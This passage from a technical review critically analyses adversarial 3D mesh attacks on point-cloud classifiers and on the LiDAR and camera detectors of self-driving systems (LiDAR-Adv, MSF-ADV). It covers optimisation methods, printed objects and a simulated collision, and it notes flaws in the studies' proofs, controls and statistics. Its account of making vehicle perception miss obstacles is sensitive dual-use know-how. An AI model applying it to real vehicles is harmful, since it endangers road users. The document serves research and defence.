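The main tests used Manifold40, with one random wrong class as the target for each object. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers themselves and ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. They sampled each adversarial mesh five times, drawing 1,024 points each time. In this resampling test, Mesh Attack succeeded 90.23% of the time on PointNet, 98.03% on PointNet++ and 59.44% on DGCNN.

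They then picked 15 of the successful attacks on PointNet at random, printed them on a desktop printer and scanned them with a handheld scanner. Twelve of the 15 still fooled PointNet, compared with 11 of 15 for GeoA3. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 52% to 96%, so a difference of one print is no evidence that the attacks differ in success rate.

The improvement lies almost entirely in the earlier step. Multiplying the two rates for PointNet gives

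$$0.9023 \times \frac{12}{15} \approx 0.72,$$

so about 72% of attempts would pass both tests, compared with about 14% for GeoA3. With only 15 prints, the estimate could be as low as 47% or as high as 86%.

The adversarial meshes also worked against MeshNet, a classifier that takes triangles as input instead of points. MeshNet correctly labels 91.92% of ordinary ModelNet40 test objects, but its accuracy fell to between 25% and 31% on meshes computed to fool four point-cloud networks. The test was black-box and digital, with the meshes fed straight to the network. The paper gives no accuracy for MeshNet on unmodified Manifold40 meshes, so part of the drop may come from the change of dataset.

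### How fair the comparison with earlier attacks is

Zhang and colleagues compare their 90.23% success rate on PointNet with 19.65% for GeoA3 and 14.78% for the kNN attack. They took the two older figures from the GeoA3 paper rather than rerunning the attacks. Wen and colleagues had obtained those figures under different conditions, using their own trained classifiers, the original ModelNet40 and clouds of 10,000 points. The comparison also does not match the size of the changes. Mesh Attack could move each vertex by up to 0.1, while GeoA3 balanced distance penalties against attack success.

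Mesh Attack's success rate depends heavily on the version of the dataset. On the 250 objects, it succeeded 85.4% of the time with closed meshes and 57.2% with meshes that had gaps or other defects. The older attacks start from points, so cleaner meshes might help them less. The lower rate is still nearly three times GeoA3's, but the 250 objects come from ten classes that PointNet recognises well, while the GeoA3 test covered all 40 classes.

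Later measurements partly address the concern about the size of the changes. Miao and colleagues report average Chamfer distances from the original objects of 0.0054 for Mesh Attack on PointNet, 0.0066 for GeoA3 and 0.0034 for the kNN attack. By this measure, Mesh Attack changed the objects less than GeoA3 did, so larger changes don't explain its better results. But Chamfer distance is insensitive to a few large spurs, and GeoA3's value presumably includes reconstruction errors.

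Miao's group also ran Mesh Attack and got success rates of 88.10% on PointNet, 94.79% on PointNet++ and 66.79% on DGCNN, all within eight percentage points of the original figures. For the older attacks, their main table repeats the numbers from the GeoA3 paper to the second decimal. A separate table gives much higher rates for these attacks on PointNet, 32.15% for the kNN attack and 40.87% for GeoA3, compared with 93.39% for Mesh Attack. They don't explain what changed, but possibly any wrong label counted as a success. Mesh Attack has a much higher success rate in both tables, but the ratio between the methods falls from more than four in the main table to little more than two in the separate one.

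### What survival costs in centimetres

The maximum allowed displacement strongly affects the success rate. If an offset $\Delta_i$ exceeds this limit, the program shortens it to the limit and keeps its direction. Zhang and colleagues varied the limit in resampling tests on PointNet.

Converting the limits to centimetres requires knowing the scale of the meshes, but Zhang and colleagues call them "normalized" without giving the size. The table assumes the usual radius of 1, which Shi, Chen and colleagues also use in *RDPA* (2025). It shows two objects because "50 cm" can describe both a slender object 50 cm long, with a radius of 25 cm, and a cube with 50 cm sides, with a radius of 43 cm.

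| Displacement limit | Success rate, resampling test | Slender object, 50 cm long | Cube, 50 cm sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.5% | 0.5 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 0.04 | 23.8% | 1.0 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 0.06 | 54.4% | 1.5 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 0.08 | 74.1% | 2.0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 0.10 | 85.4% | 2.5 cm | 4.3 cm |

If the group instead scaled the meshes to fit a unit cube, a limit of 0.1 would be 5 cm for both objects. The figures are also the most any one vertex could move, and many vertices may move less.

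On either scale, an attack usually succeeds only if its limit lets parts of a 50 cm object move by centimetres. Zhang and colleagues say that at very small limits the surface looks like that of an object worn by everyday use, but attacks at those limits rarely succeeded. At large limits, which they advise against, flying vertices returned despite the penalties. Thin parts distort first. For example, on a chair 1 m tall, a limit of 0.1 allows at least 5 cm of movement, more than twice the thickness of a 2 cm seat.

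Mesh resolution and the number of sampled points involve the same trade-off between success and appearance. With 8,000 sampled points, the success rate was 86.6% for meshes of 500 triangles, 96.3% for 2,000, 85.4% for 8,000 and 46.7% for 32,000. Very coarse meshes can't represent a complex object well, and the finest ones came out oddly deformed. On 8,000-triangle meshes, reducing the number of sampled points from 8,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate from 85.4% to 97.2%, but the resulting objects looked worse.

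### Miao's curvature penalty

Miao and colleagues wanted a mesh attack whose results would look natural. They published pictures of Mesh Attack's output with spurs and self-crossing surfaces. Their own method, the ε-isometric attack (ε-ISO), is designed to keep the lengths of curves on the surface nearly constant. A map between two surfaces that preserves all such lengths is an isometry. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is an isometry because every line drawn on the paper keeps its length.

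Controlling the length of every possible curve is impractical, so the optimiser controls Gaussian curvature instead. At any point of a smooth surface, the bending is strongest in one direction and weakest in the direction at right angles to it. Gaussian curvature $K$ is the product of these two curvatures. It is positive on a ball, negative on a saddle, and zero on a flat sheet or a tube. On a mesh, the program computes it at each vertex from the angles $\theta_i$ of the triangles that meet there and the area $A$ around the vertex:

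$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A(v)}.$$

On a flat patch the angles add up to a full turn, 360°, so $K = 0$. At the corner of a cube they add up to 270°. If six equal triangles with sides of 0.11 lie flat and the attack raises their shared corner by 0.03, the sum falls to about 346°. The penalty is the average squared change over all $n_v$ vertices:

$$R_{Gauss} = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{v} \big(K(v') - K(v)\big)^2,$$

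where $v'$ is the vertex $v$ after the attack has moved it. Unlike Mesh Attack's smoothness penalties, this term compares the object with its original and therefore doesn't reward the rounding of real corners.

The penalty does not prevent parallel ridges, because a corrugated sheet is flat in one direction and so has zero Gaussian curvature everywhere. Miao and colleagues kept the Laplacian and edge penalties, which limit such ridges. In their pictures, lowering the edge penalty produced large areas where the surface crossed itself, while lowering the Laplacian penalty left uneven patches and minor crossings.

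### A stretched sheet and the theorem

The justification for the curvature penalty is a theorem. Miao and colleagues define a map $\varphi$ as ε-isometric if some constant $n$ exists for which every local curve $C$, with length $s(C)$, satisfies

$$(1 - n\epsilon)\,s(C) \;<\; s(\varphi(C)) \;<\; (1 + n\epsilon)\,s(C).$$

According to the theorem, two surfaces are $\epsilon$-isometric if the Gaussian curvature at every point of one differs by less than $\epsilon$ from the curvature at its image on the other.

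Stretching a flat rubber sheet to twice its size in both directions, so that $\varphi(x,y) = (2x, 2y)$, doubles all the lengths. But the curvature is zero before and after, so the condition still holds for every positive $\epsilon$.

This refutes the theorem if the constant $n$ must have the same value for every $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1/(2n)$, for example, no curve may grow by 50% or more, but these have grown by 100%. The definition as written, however, lets $n$ depend on $\epsilon$. Choosing $n = 2/\epsilon$ allows any length below three times the original, so the stretched sheet satisfies the definition. The definition then rules out almost nothing, because a large enough $n$ allows any finite amount of stretching, and a smoothly rounded coffee mug would be ε-isometric to a doughnut for every $\epsilon$.

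The proof goes wrong where it compares the two surfaces. It describes each point by its distance $\rho$ from a centre, measured along the surface, and by its direction $\theta$. For constant positive curvature, the length $ds$ of a short step then follows

$$ds^2 = d\rho^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sin^2(\sqrt{K}\rho)\,d\theta^2.$$

Miao and colleagues evaluate this formula on both surfaces at the same $\rho$ and $\theta$, and find that the squared lengths differ by less than $\epsilon\,\rho^4 d\theta^2/3$. But $\varphi$ can change $\rho$. On the rubber sheet, it sends a point at distance $\rho$ to distance $2\rho$. The formula is $ds^2 = d\rho^2 + \rho^2 d\theta^2$ both before and after stretching, so comparing lengths at the same $\rho$ and $\theta$ shows no difference despite the stretch.

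The argument does support the weaker claim that if two small patches have nearly equal curvature, some map between them nearly preserves lengths. The proof treats curvature as constant within each patch. Under such a map, the circumference of a circle of radius $\rho$ around the centre changes by a fraction of about $\epsilon\rho^2/6$. The attack may apply a different map to the vertices.

The converse, which Gauss proved, is a sounder basis for the penalty. A true isometry leaves Gaussian curvature unchanged, so a change in curvature means there has been some stretching. The penalty therefore catches many distortions but misses the stretching of flat parts, which are common in furniture. The other two penalties don't catch this stretching either, because inside a regularly meshed flat panel each vertex stays at the mean position of its neighbours and no fold appears.

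The experiments don't depend on the theorem. On PointNet, ε-ISO's average Chamfer distance was 0.0031, compared with 0.0054 for Mesh Attack, so the missing limit on stretching did not lead to larger changes on average. The average squared change in curvature was 0.0004, compared with 0.0048, but this comparison favours ε-ISO because it optimises exactly this quantity. Miao and colleagues also tried mean curvature, which is the average of the two bending values instead of their product, and the objects look rougher in their published pictures.

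### Searching for the worst transformation

ε-ISO's other addition deals with changes in how the classifier receives the object, such as rotations. Expectation over transformation optimises for the average of many random draws, and an average can hide a weakness. If an attack fails for 5% of rotations, the optimiser may gain more by strengthening the other 95%. Miao and colleagues replaced random draws with a search for transformations that defeat the attack, a method they call maxima over transformation, or MaxOT:

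$$\min_{M^{adv}} \;\max_{T^* \subset T}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\big[L_{ce}(t(S(M^{adv})),\, y^*)\big] + \beta R.$$

Here $S$ samples points from the mesh, $T$ is the set of possible transformations, and $L_{ce}$ is a loss that falls as the target class $y^*$ becomes more probable. $R$ stands for the penalties and $\beta$ for their weight. Taken literally, the inner maximum would always pick the single worst transformation, because adding milder ones lowers the average. In practice, the program collects several bad transformations in this way:

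1. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the losses of the transformations tried so far. The model predicts the loss for untried ones and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Start from an untried transformation with a high predicted loss, a very uncertain prediction, or both. This step is Bayesian optimisation.
3. Follow the gradient from there to make the transformation more harmful to the attack.
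4. Add the result to the set and repeat.

The optimiser then changes the mesh to withstand the whole set. The table lists the resampling results for Mesh Attack and ε-ISO, all from targeted, white-box attacks.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh Attack, as Zhang and colleagues report it | 90.23% | 98.03% | 59.44% |
| Mesh Attack, rerun by Miao and colleagues | 88.10% | 94.79% | 66.79% |
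| ε-ISO, no rotation | 98.45% | 99.58% | 84.16% |
| ε-ISO under rotation, random draws | 76.20% | 74.28% | 65.72% |
| ε-ISO under rotation, MaxOT with random starting points | 80.59% | 81.09% | 70.25% |
| ε-ISO under rotation, full MaxOT | 82.50% | 84.14% | 72.40% |

MaxOT gained six to ten percentage points over random draws. About 70% of the gain on each network came from searching for bad rotations, and the rest from choosing the starting points by Bayesian optimisation.

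However, making the attack robust to rotation more than doubled the average Chamfer distance on all three networks. On PointNet, it rose from 0.0031 to 0.0074, while the success rate fell by 16 percentage points. As with Mesh Attack's displacement limit, an attack that has to withstand harder conditions needs a larger change to the object.

Stronger smoothing lowers the attack's success rate. At its default weight, the Laplacian penalty lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on each of the three networks. At 20 times that weight, the success rate without rotation fell to 69.45% on PointNet and 52.46% on DGCNN. Raising the edge penalty to 20 times its default lowered those rates to 63.01% and 42.35%.

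### Fifty pairs of prints

Miao and colleagues ran a much larger scanner test than earlier groups. They printed 100 objects, 50 made with MaxOT and the corresponding 50 with random draws, and scanned them with the same model of close-range scanner that Tsai's group had used. The attack on PointNet succeeded in 80.12% of cases with MaxOT and 72.36% with random draws.

These rates are close to the 82.50% and 76.20% from the resampling test. Miao and colleagues say they chose the objects at random from that experiment and don't mention excluding failures. If they included failures, 80.12% is the overall success rate from a new object to a scanned print, and printing lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. If they printed only successes, as Zhang's and Wen's groups did, the overall rate would be about 66%.

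With 50 prints, each success adds two percentage points, so neither 80.12% nor 72.36% is possible if every print counts once. The group may have taken several samples from each scan and averaged the results, but the paper doesn't explain the figures. The nearest whole numbers are 40 and 36 successes, which gives MaxOT an advantage of four prints. Even if the methods differed on only those four pairs, the same method would win all four by chance one time in eight. The rotation results are therefore much better evidence for MaxOT than the prints are.

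Miao and colleagues also claim that earlier attacks could not remain effective after printing because rough and self-crossing surfaces interfere with the scan, but 12 of Zhang's 15 prints had remained effective. Miao and colleagues did not test this claim, since all 100 of their prints came from their own attack.

### Later attacks and newer classifiers

All the Mesh Attack and ε-ISO prints were tested on PointNet, a network from 2016. Tang and colleagues later ran both attacks against newer classifiers, but only in digital tests that counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives their ModelNet40 results for three networks. PCT uses transformers, Mamba3D uses a more recent alternative to them, and PointMLP uses simpler layers. The last two columns show black-box tests, in which the attacker computed the perturbation for PointNet.

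| Classifier | Mesh Attack, white-box | ε-ISO, white-box | Mesh Attack, computed for PointNet | ε-ISO, computed for PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMLP | 100% | 95.54% | 5.83% | 12.50% |
| PCT | 97.92% | 93.75% | 31.82% | 30.53% |
| Mamba3D | 99.87% | 99.22% | 56.03% | 19.26% |

Both attacks work almost every time when the attacker has access to the network, so a newer design alone doesn't make a network safer in this setting. Without access, the results vary too much between networks to support a general rule. Mesh Attack's objects fooled the older PointNet++ 74.02% of the time, and ε-ISO's fooled it 13.28% of the time. Miao and colleagues had reported 47.6% for ε-ISO on the same pair of networks, and left Mesh Attack out of that comparison. The two papers don't give enough detail to explain why their ε-ISO results differ.

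Mesh Attack did better than ε-ISO on several unfamiliar networks, but its objects were rougher. On PointNet, its average roughness on Tang's Laplacian measure was 7.456, about eight times ε-ISO's 0.934. Larger distortions probably carry over better to other networks because they depend less on the details of one network, but they are also easier for a person to notice.

Tang and colleagues printed some objects from their cage-based attack in 2025. They report that "some samples" fooled PointNet after scanning, but don't say how many they printed or how many failed. They also rebuilt the meshes from deformed point clouds, although they could have avoided reconstruction by applying the same cage deformation to the original mesh's vertices.

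*Topo-ADV* (2026) returns to perturbing points, using gradients to alter topological features such as the number of holes. Its success rates reached up to 100% on PointNet and DGCNN in digital tests. Mesh Attack and ε-ISO can't open or close holes because they move vertices without changing the list of triangles. To print a Topo-ADV point cloud, however, an attacker would again have to reconstruct a surface from it.

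## A simulated LiDAR inside the optimisation: LiDAR-Adv

Mesh Attack and ε-ISO sample their meshes evenly from all sides, roughly as a close-range scanner does. An attack on a vehicle's detector has to work with a LiDAR's sparse, one-sided scans. Cao and colleagues addressed this in 2019, two years before Mesh Attack, by simulating a LiDAR inside the optimisation. Their attack, LiDAR-Adv, starts with a cube mesh, moves its vertices, and computes at each step which points a sensor on a car would record from the new shape. The attack targeted Apollo 2.0, and its main goal was to keep Apollo from detecting the object.

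### Casting beams into a real road scan

The simulation begins with a real scan of a road without the object. With the sensor at the origin, each recorded point $p_i'$ also gives the direction of the beam that produced it:

$$r_i = \frac{p_i'}{\|p_i'\|}.$$

The program then places the mesh $S$ in the scene and works out what each beam would record:

$$p_i = \arg\min_{p}\Big\{\|p\| \;:\; p = p_i' \;\text{ or }\; p = t\,r_i,\; t>0,\; p \in \partial S\Big\}.$$

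Here $\partial S$ is the surface of the object. For each beam $i$, the simulation compares the original road point with every point where the beam crosses the object, and keeps the one nearest to the sensor. A beam that hits the object therefore no longer returns its road point, so the background behind the object disappears as it would in a real scan. For a sensor 1.8 m above the road and a 50 cm cube 10 m away, the missing strip of road extends about 4 m beyond the cube.

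The road points and the beam directions include the irregularities of a real sensor, but the points on the object are cleaner than real ones because ray casting gives them exact ranges. Ray casting doesn't give them an echo strength, which Apollo uses for two of its eight features. Cao and colleagues don't explain what value they gave the simulated points.

The nearest-point rule also lets an optimiser make the object look smaller by pushing part of it underground, where a printed object can't go. The beam reaches the road before the buried part of the mesh, so the simulation keeps the road point. LiDAR-Adv discourages this only through a general penalty on large displacements. The group's next attack, in 2021, added a penalty for any change in the height of the object's lowest point.

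Cao and colleagues say the beam directions came from a Riegl VMX-1HA, a scanner for mapping roads, when they describe their method, but from a Velodyne HDL-64E when they describe their experiments. The Velodyne probably supplied the beams behind the reported results, because the experiments used about 2,000 horizontal angles and about 60 vertical ones, which fits a sensor with 64 lasers. Their road test used an HDL-64E, so if the beams came from the Riegl, the shape also worked under a scanning pattern it was not computed for.

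### Gradients for the vertices

The optimiser has to know how the recorded points change when a vertex moves. Suppose beam $i$ hits a triangle with unit normal $n$, at a point whose barycentric weights for the three corners are $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. The geometry of a line meeting a plane then gives the change in range $t_i$ for a movement of corner $v_j$:

$$\frac{\partial t_i}{\partial v_j} = \frac{\lambda_j\, n}{\langle n, r_i\rangle}.$$

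As with a patch shifted as a whole, only movement along the normal changes the range.

However, the formula covers only beams that already hit the triangle. If the object's edge misses another beam by a millimetre, the gradient does not show that a tiny movement would add a point. With ordinary ray casting, the optimiser can adjust the depth of existing points, but it gains and loses points only by accident.

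### Why counting blocks gradients

Apollo sorts the points into grid cells before its neural network runs, and this step blocks the gradients. Suppose the cells are one unit wide and a point is at 0.30. Moving it to 0.31 leaves it in the same cell, so the cell's point count doesn't change and the derivative is zero. If the point crosses the boundary at 1.0, that cell's count drops by one and the next cell's rises by one, so the derivative doesn't exist there. A gradient-based optimiser gets no useful direction in either case.

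LiDAR-Adv replaces the count with a soft version that shares each point among the eight cells whose centres surround it. If $d^x$, $d^y$ and $d^z$ are the distances from point $i$ to the centre of cell $c$ along the three axes, measured in cell widths, the soft count is

$$G(c) = \sum_i w(d_{ic}^x)\, w(d_{ic}^y)\, w(d_{ic}^z).$$

The simplest weight is $w(d) = 1 - d$, which gives trilinear interpolation. A point that is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its own cell then counts as $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$ of a point there, and the other seven cells share the rest. If the point moves 0.01 closer to the centre along the first axis, that cell's share rises to about 0.510. The derivative of the share with respect to the point's position is no longer zero, so the network's gradients can reach the vertices.

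But Apollo would have counted one whole point in that cell, not half of one. Cao and colleagues found that this error made it harder for shapes optimised on the soft counts to fool the real system. They therefore switched to a steeper weight:

$$w(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \tanh\big(\mu\,(d - \tfrac12)\big)\Big].$$

This weight is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, with a smooth step at the boundary. (The formula printed in 2019 puts the step a full cell width from the centre, which would count one point in all eight cells. The version here follows the group's 2021 paper.)

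The constant $\mu$ sets how steep the step is. With $\mu = 10$, a point a tenth of a cell inside the boundary counts as 0.88, which is inaccurate but leaves a strong gradient. With $\mu = 100$, the same point counts as 1 to many decimal places, and its gradient is almost zero. In the 2021 attack, Cao's group measured success rates of 75% for $\mu = 10$, 100% for $\mu = 100$ and 60% for $\mu = 1{,}000$ in 20 road scenes. No other setting they varied had as consistent an effect when raised or lowered. A mixed version of LiDAR-Adv combined the steep weight with a linear one to keep some gradient everywhere.

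The program computes the other features from the soft counts. For the mean height in a column of cells, it multiplies each cell's height by its count, adds the results and divides by the total count. The maximum height depends on whether each cell is occupied, a yes-or-no value that has the same problem as counting. The program uses the exact value to compute the feature, and replaces it with a smooth function of the count to compute the gradient.

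### What LiDAR-Adv minimises

To hide the object, the optimiser lowers the network's confidence in the cells that the object occupies. Apollo discards a group of cells if its average confidence is below 0.1, so the attack doesn't have to produce any particular wrong answer. It also doesn't need gradients through the later steps that group the cells and draw boxes.

A penalty keeps the shape smooth. If $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, the penalty is

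$$L_r = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2 + \beta \sum_i \|\Delta v_i\|^2.$$

The first part compares the displacements of neighbouring vertices rather than their positions, so, unlike Mesh Attack's smoothness penalties, it doesn't decrease when the optimiser rounds off the cube's corners.

For black-box attacks, Cao and colleagues tried an evolutionary search. It adds random noise to the vertices to create 500 variants, keeps the five that lower the detector's confidence most, and repeats. The search needs the detector's scores but not gradients or soft counts.

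### Results in simulated scans

The group ran resampling tests on objects of two sizes, at 45 combinations of position and orientation each.

| Object | LiDAR-Adv | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 32 of 45 (71%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| 75 cm | 23 of 45 (51%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

Both methods did worse with the larger object, as expected, since its front has 2.25 times the area and so receives about 2.25 times as many points. It is less certain that using gradients helps. Over both sizes, LiDAR-Adv succeeded 55 times out of 90 and the black-box search 44 times, a difference that could be chance. The gradient-based shapes looked smoother in the published pictures. Cao and colleagues also don't report how often the plain cubes were detected at the same 45 placements, so some of the missed detections may not be due to the attack.

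For printing, Cao and colleagues used expectation over transformation to optimise one shape for several placements at once. A shape optimised for nine positions in a square 1 m across evaded Apollo at all nine, and another evaded it at every angle tested between −10° and 10°.

LiDAR-Adv also tested placements not used in the optimisation. The attack succeeded in 96 of 100 tests at distances of up to 50 cm from the original placements, and in 91 of 100 between 50 cm and 1 m. At new orientations within 10°, it succeeded in 37 of 40. The shapes clearly work beyond the positions they were optimised for, but a metre is a short distance on a road, and these tests don't cover a car's whole approach.

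LiDAR-Adv could also change an object's label instead of hiding the object. The group tried four wrong labels for each of four starting shapes (a cube, a sphere, a tetrahedron and a cylinder) and succeeded in 12 of the 16 cases. They tested this only in simulated scans.

### One printed object on a road

For the LiDAR test, Cao and colleagues printed an adversarial object at full size, put it on a road and drove past it with an HDL-64E on the car. They then ran the recorded scans through Apollo, which missed the object in all 36 frames. They repeated the drive with a plain box of the same size, and Apollo detected it in 12 of 18 frames.

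The control is the weak part of this experiment. Apollo missed an ordinary box a third of the time, so an object of this size was already near its detection limit under these conditions. The adversarial shape may have needed only a small effect to reduce the detection rate from two-thirds to zero. If the misses happened mostly at the far end of the drive, where the box received few points, a fair comparison would match frames at equal distances, but the published counts don't separate frames by distance. The two drives were also at different speeds, which Cao and colleagues say is why the numbers of frames differ.

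The 36 frames span less than four seconds at ten turns a second, and successive frames show the same object from almost the same position, so they are not independent trials. If they were, luck could not plausibly explain the result, because an object that Apollo missed a third of the time would go undetected in 36 frames in a row less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts. The project page for *LiDAR-Adv* lists videos of the adversarial object in the middle and on the right, which shows some variation in placement, but the test still involved only one object, one sensor and one detector.

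The comparison doesn't isolate the cause either, because the control was a box rather than a plain cube printed in the same material and finish. A second print with random bumps of the same size would have shown whether the computed shape was needed or any rough surface would have worked.

The drive shows that a shape computed with simulated beams can go undetected by a real LiDAR system. This was new in 2019 and had not been attempted in any of the classifier attacks. The drive doesn't give a success rate for other objects, and multiplying its 100% by the 71% from simulation would be meaningless, because the printed object came from the optimisation over many placements.

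### Adding a camera

Many self-driving systems combine LiDAR with cameras, and an object that only the LiDAR misses may still show up in the image. Two years later, largely the same group extended the attack to both sensors in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). They named the new version MSF-ADV, after multi-sensor fusion.

A change of shape affects both sensors, so MSF-ADV leaves the object's colours alone and moves only the vertices. At each step, one program casts LiDAR beams at the mesh and another renders it into a photograph of the same road. The measured positions of the two sensors on the car keep the two views consistent. The full problem is

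$$\min_{S^a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda L_r(S^a, S)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S^a, S) \le \epsilon,$$

where $S$ is the ordinary object, $S^a$ the adversarial one, and $T$ a range of positions and small rotations. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each coordinate of each vertex, and after every step the program pulls back any coordinate that has gone beyond it.

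The systems under attack, Apollo and Autoware.AI, run separate networks for LiDAR and camera data and merge the detections by fixed rules. These rules have no useful gradient, so $L_a$ is the sum of the two networks' confidence scores. If neither network detects the object, it cannot appear in the merged output under any rule. The group counted an attack as a success only when both networks missed the object.

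### How small a change was enough

The resampling tests used 100 scenes from KITTI and placed the object 7 m ahead of the car, a distance Cao and colleagues give as the braking distance at 25 mph. The systems detected the unaltered object in every scene. An altered 1 m traffic cone and an altered bench evaded both networks in all 100 scenes, and an altered toy car large enough for a child evaded them in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on which networks the group combined.

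The next table shows how the cone fared against the newest Apollo networks under different limits, along with two comparison methods.

| Change to the cone | Limit on each coordinate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV | 2 cm | 100% |
| MSF-ADV | 1 cm | 93% |
| MSF-ADV | 0.5 cm | 76% |
| Genetic search without gradients | 2 cm | 9% |
| Random noise, average shift 3.35 cm | none | 8% |

The random noise serves as a control, which the 2019 experiment lacked. It moved the vertices about as far as the 2 cm attack did but rarely hid the cone, so roughness alone doesn't explain the result, at least in simulation.

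Gradients made a far bigger difference here than in 2019, when the evolutionary search did nearly as well as LiDAR-Adv. This is probably because the earlier search had no such tight limit on how far it could distort the object. Finding a shape that stays within 2 cm and works against two networks at once is much harder. The genetic search was also limited to 2,000 trial shapes per scene and might have improved with more.

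The attack used almost all of the movement it was allowed. With a limit of 2 cm on each of three coordinates, a vertex's shifts can add up to at most 6 cm, and the average for the cone was 5.92 cm. (The reported average straight-line shift of 3.28 cm can't be quite right, because coordinate shifts that add up to 5.92 cm imply at least 3.42 cm.) MSF-ADV's 76% success rate with a limit of half a centimetre is far higher than the 5.5% Mesh Attack achieved with limits of that order on a 50 cm object, but the tasks are very different. Mesh Attack had to produce one chosen wrong class, while MSF-ADV only had to make two networks miss a small object.

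Half a centimetre is also well below the range errors of an HDL-64E. The simulated points on the cone do not include these errors, and Cao and colleagues report no test of the smallest limits with a real sensor.

Expectation over transformation made the attack more reliable during an approach. Across three distance ranges covering 5 to 35 m, it raised the average success rate from about 80% to 96%. The rate barely changed with distance, but success at long range is harder to attribute to the attack. At 30 m, the HDL-64E records only about a dozen points on a cone of this size, so an ordinary cone may also go undetected. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the networks detected the plain cone in these ranges.

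On average, a shape computed for one combination of networks also fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time. The networks all came from two open-source systems, and some combinations shared a network, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the shapes would fool an unrelated system.

### Could anyone print it, and would anyone notice?

The smoothness penalty mattered a great deal for printing because it reduced the share of the cone's triangles that crossed other triangles from 89% to 14%, while the success rate remained 100%. Simplifying the mesh afterwards cut the crossings to under 0.5% but lowered the success rate to 92%, because it slightly altered the optimised shape. Every version was closed, and a commercial printing program accepted all of them.

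Cao and colleagues also showed 105 people pictures of cones on a road and asked whether each was a valid traffic cone. The adversarial cone and the ordinary one each got a yes from about 60% of people. Cones with visibly broken shapes got fewer. The low score for the ordinary cone suggests that the artificial rendering put people off, so the study supports little more than the claim that the two looked equally acceptable in these pictures.

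### Tests of the printed cube and cone

The 2021 paper also reports a larger road test with an HDL-64E. The test took place early in the project, when the group still had a car with that sensor. The object was a 75 cm cube, printed at full size and meant to resemble a rock. The researchers drove the car around it manually and recorded it from the front and the left. The test used only the LiDAR and Apollo's 2.5 network.

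After losing access to the car, the researchers built a small road from printed paper and put a 1:6.67 scale cone on it, about 15 cm tall. They recorded the cone with an iPhone and a VLP-16 from about 45 cm away, then scaled the points up to full size. They placed an ordinary cone and an adversarial cone at the same 20 random positions.

| LiDAR test | Plain object detected | Adversarial object missed |
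|---|---|---|
| 2019 drive, LiDAR only | 12 of 18 | 36 of 36 |
| 2021 drive, 75 cm cube, LiDAR only | 84 of 99 | 107 of 108 |
| Miniature cone, LiDAR and camera, Apollo 5.5 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Miniature cone, LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The drive reported in 2021 is better evidence, because Apollo detected the plain box in 85% of the frames, compared with 67% in the other drive. But the two may not be independent. Both used an HDL-64E and an early version of Apollo, and Cao and colleagues don't say whether the drives involved the same print or overlapping recordings. Adding the frames together or counting the second drive as a replication would therefore be unsafe.

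The miniature test has the fairest design because the plain cone stood at the same positions as the adversarial one. The networks detected the plain cone at 19 of the 20 positions, and the adversarial cone evaded both networks at 18 of those 19. The last row of the table is a transfer test, since the group had computed the cone for the newer LiDAR network. The older combination detected the plain cone at 16 positions and missed the adversarial one at 14 of them.

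Shrinking the scene reduces a 2 cm change on a full-size cone to 3 mm on the model, and scaling the recorded points back up multiplies the sensor's range errors by 6.67. This should make the attack harder. The plain cone was scaled the same way, so the errors alone can't have hidden the adversarial one.

The distance is a bigger limitation. The 45 cm test distance corresponds to about 3 m at full size, and the group chose it because the networks detected the ordinary cone most reliably there. A car travelling at 25 mph has to detect the cone at least 7 m away to stop in time. A system that missed the cone only at 3 m would already have braked, so the miniature test can't show that a real car would hit it.

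### From a missed cone to a collision

To test the whole chain, Cao and colleagues used LGSVL, a driving simulator that fed simulated camera and LiDAR data to Apollo 5.0 and let it steer a virtual car. The car drove along a single lane at 30 km/h towards a cone. It stopped for the plain cone in all 100 runs and hit the adversarial cone in all 100. Neither sensor's network detected the adversarial cone in any frame.

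This result connects missed detections to a driving decision, which a count of frames cannot do. For the object's shape, it is still a resampling test. The 100 runs used the same map, lane and cone and differed only through small variations in the simulation, so they are close to one scenario repeated 100 times. The group never tried the attack on a real self-driving car, citing cost and safety.

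MSF-ADV also leaves open how systems that merge the two sensors inside a single neural network would respond, since both Apollo and Autoware.AI used fixed rules to merge them. Cao and colleagues suggest that adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at other positions on the car, could make the attack harder, but they didn't test this. The best of the simple defences they tested smoothed the camera and LiDAR inputs, which cut the success rate on the cone from 100% to 66% without making the system miss ordinary cones. The attacker in that test hadn't adapted the shape to the smoothing.

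By May 2021, the group had reported the problem to 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles. According to the project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, 19 had replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

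## Hiding a car or a pedestrian: rooftop meshes and OBJVanish

LiDAR-Adv and MSF-ADV made detectors miss the adversarial object itself. Such an object can also make a detector miss a car or a person, for example when the object is cargo on the car's roof or a wheelchair the person is pushing. Tu and colleagues studied cars, and *OBJVanish* covers pedestrians. Both attacks change the object's shape on a scale that a LiDAR's sparse beams can record.

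A large object can affect a detector even if nobody has optimised its shape. It adds points to the scan, may hide others, and makes a familiar outline unusual. Without the rate for an ordinary object in the same place, a high success rate is therefore weak evidence that optimisation helped.

### One mesh for thousands of cars

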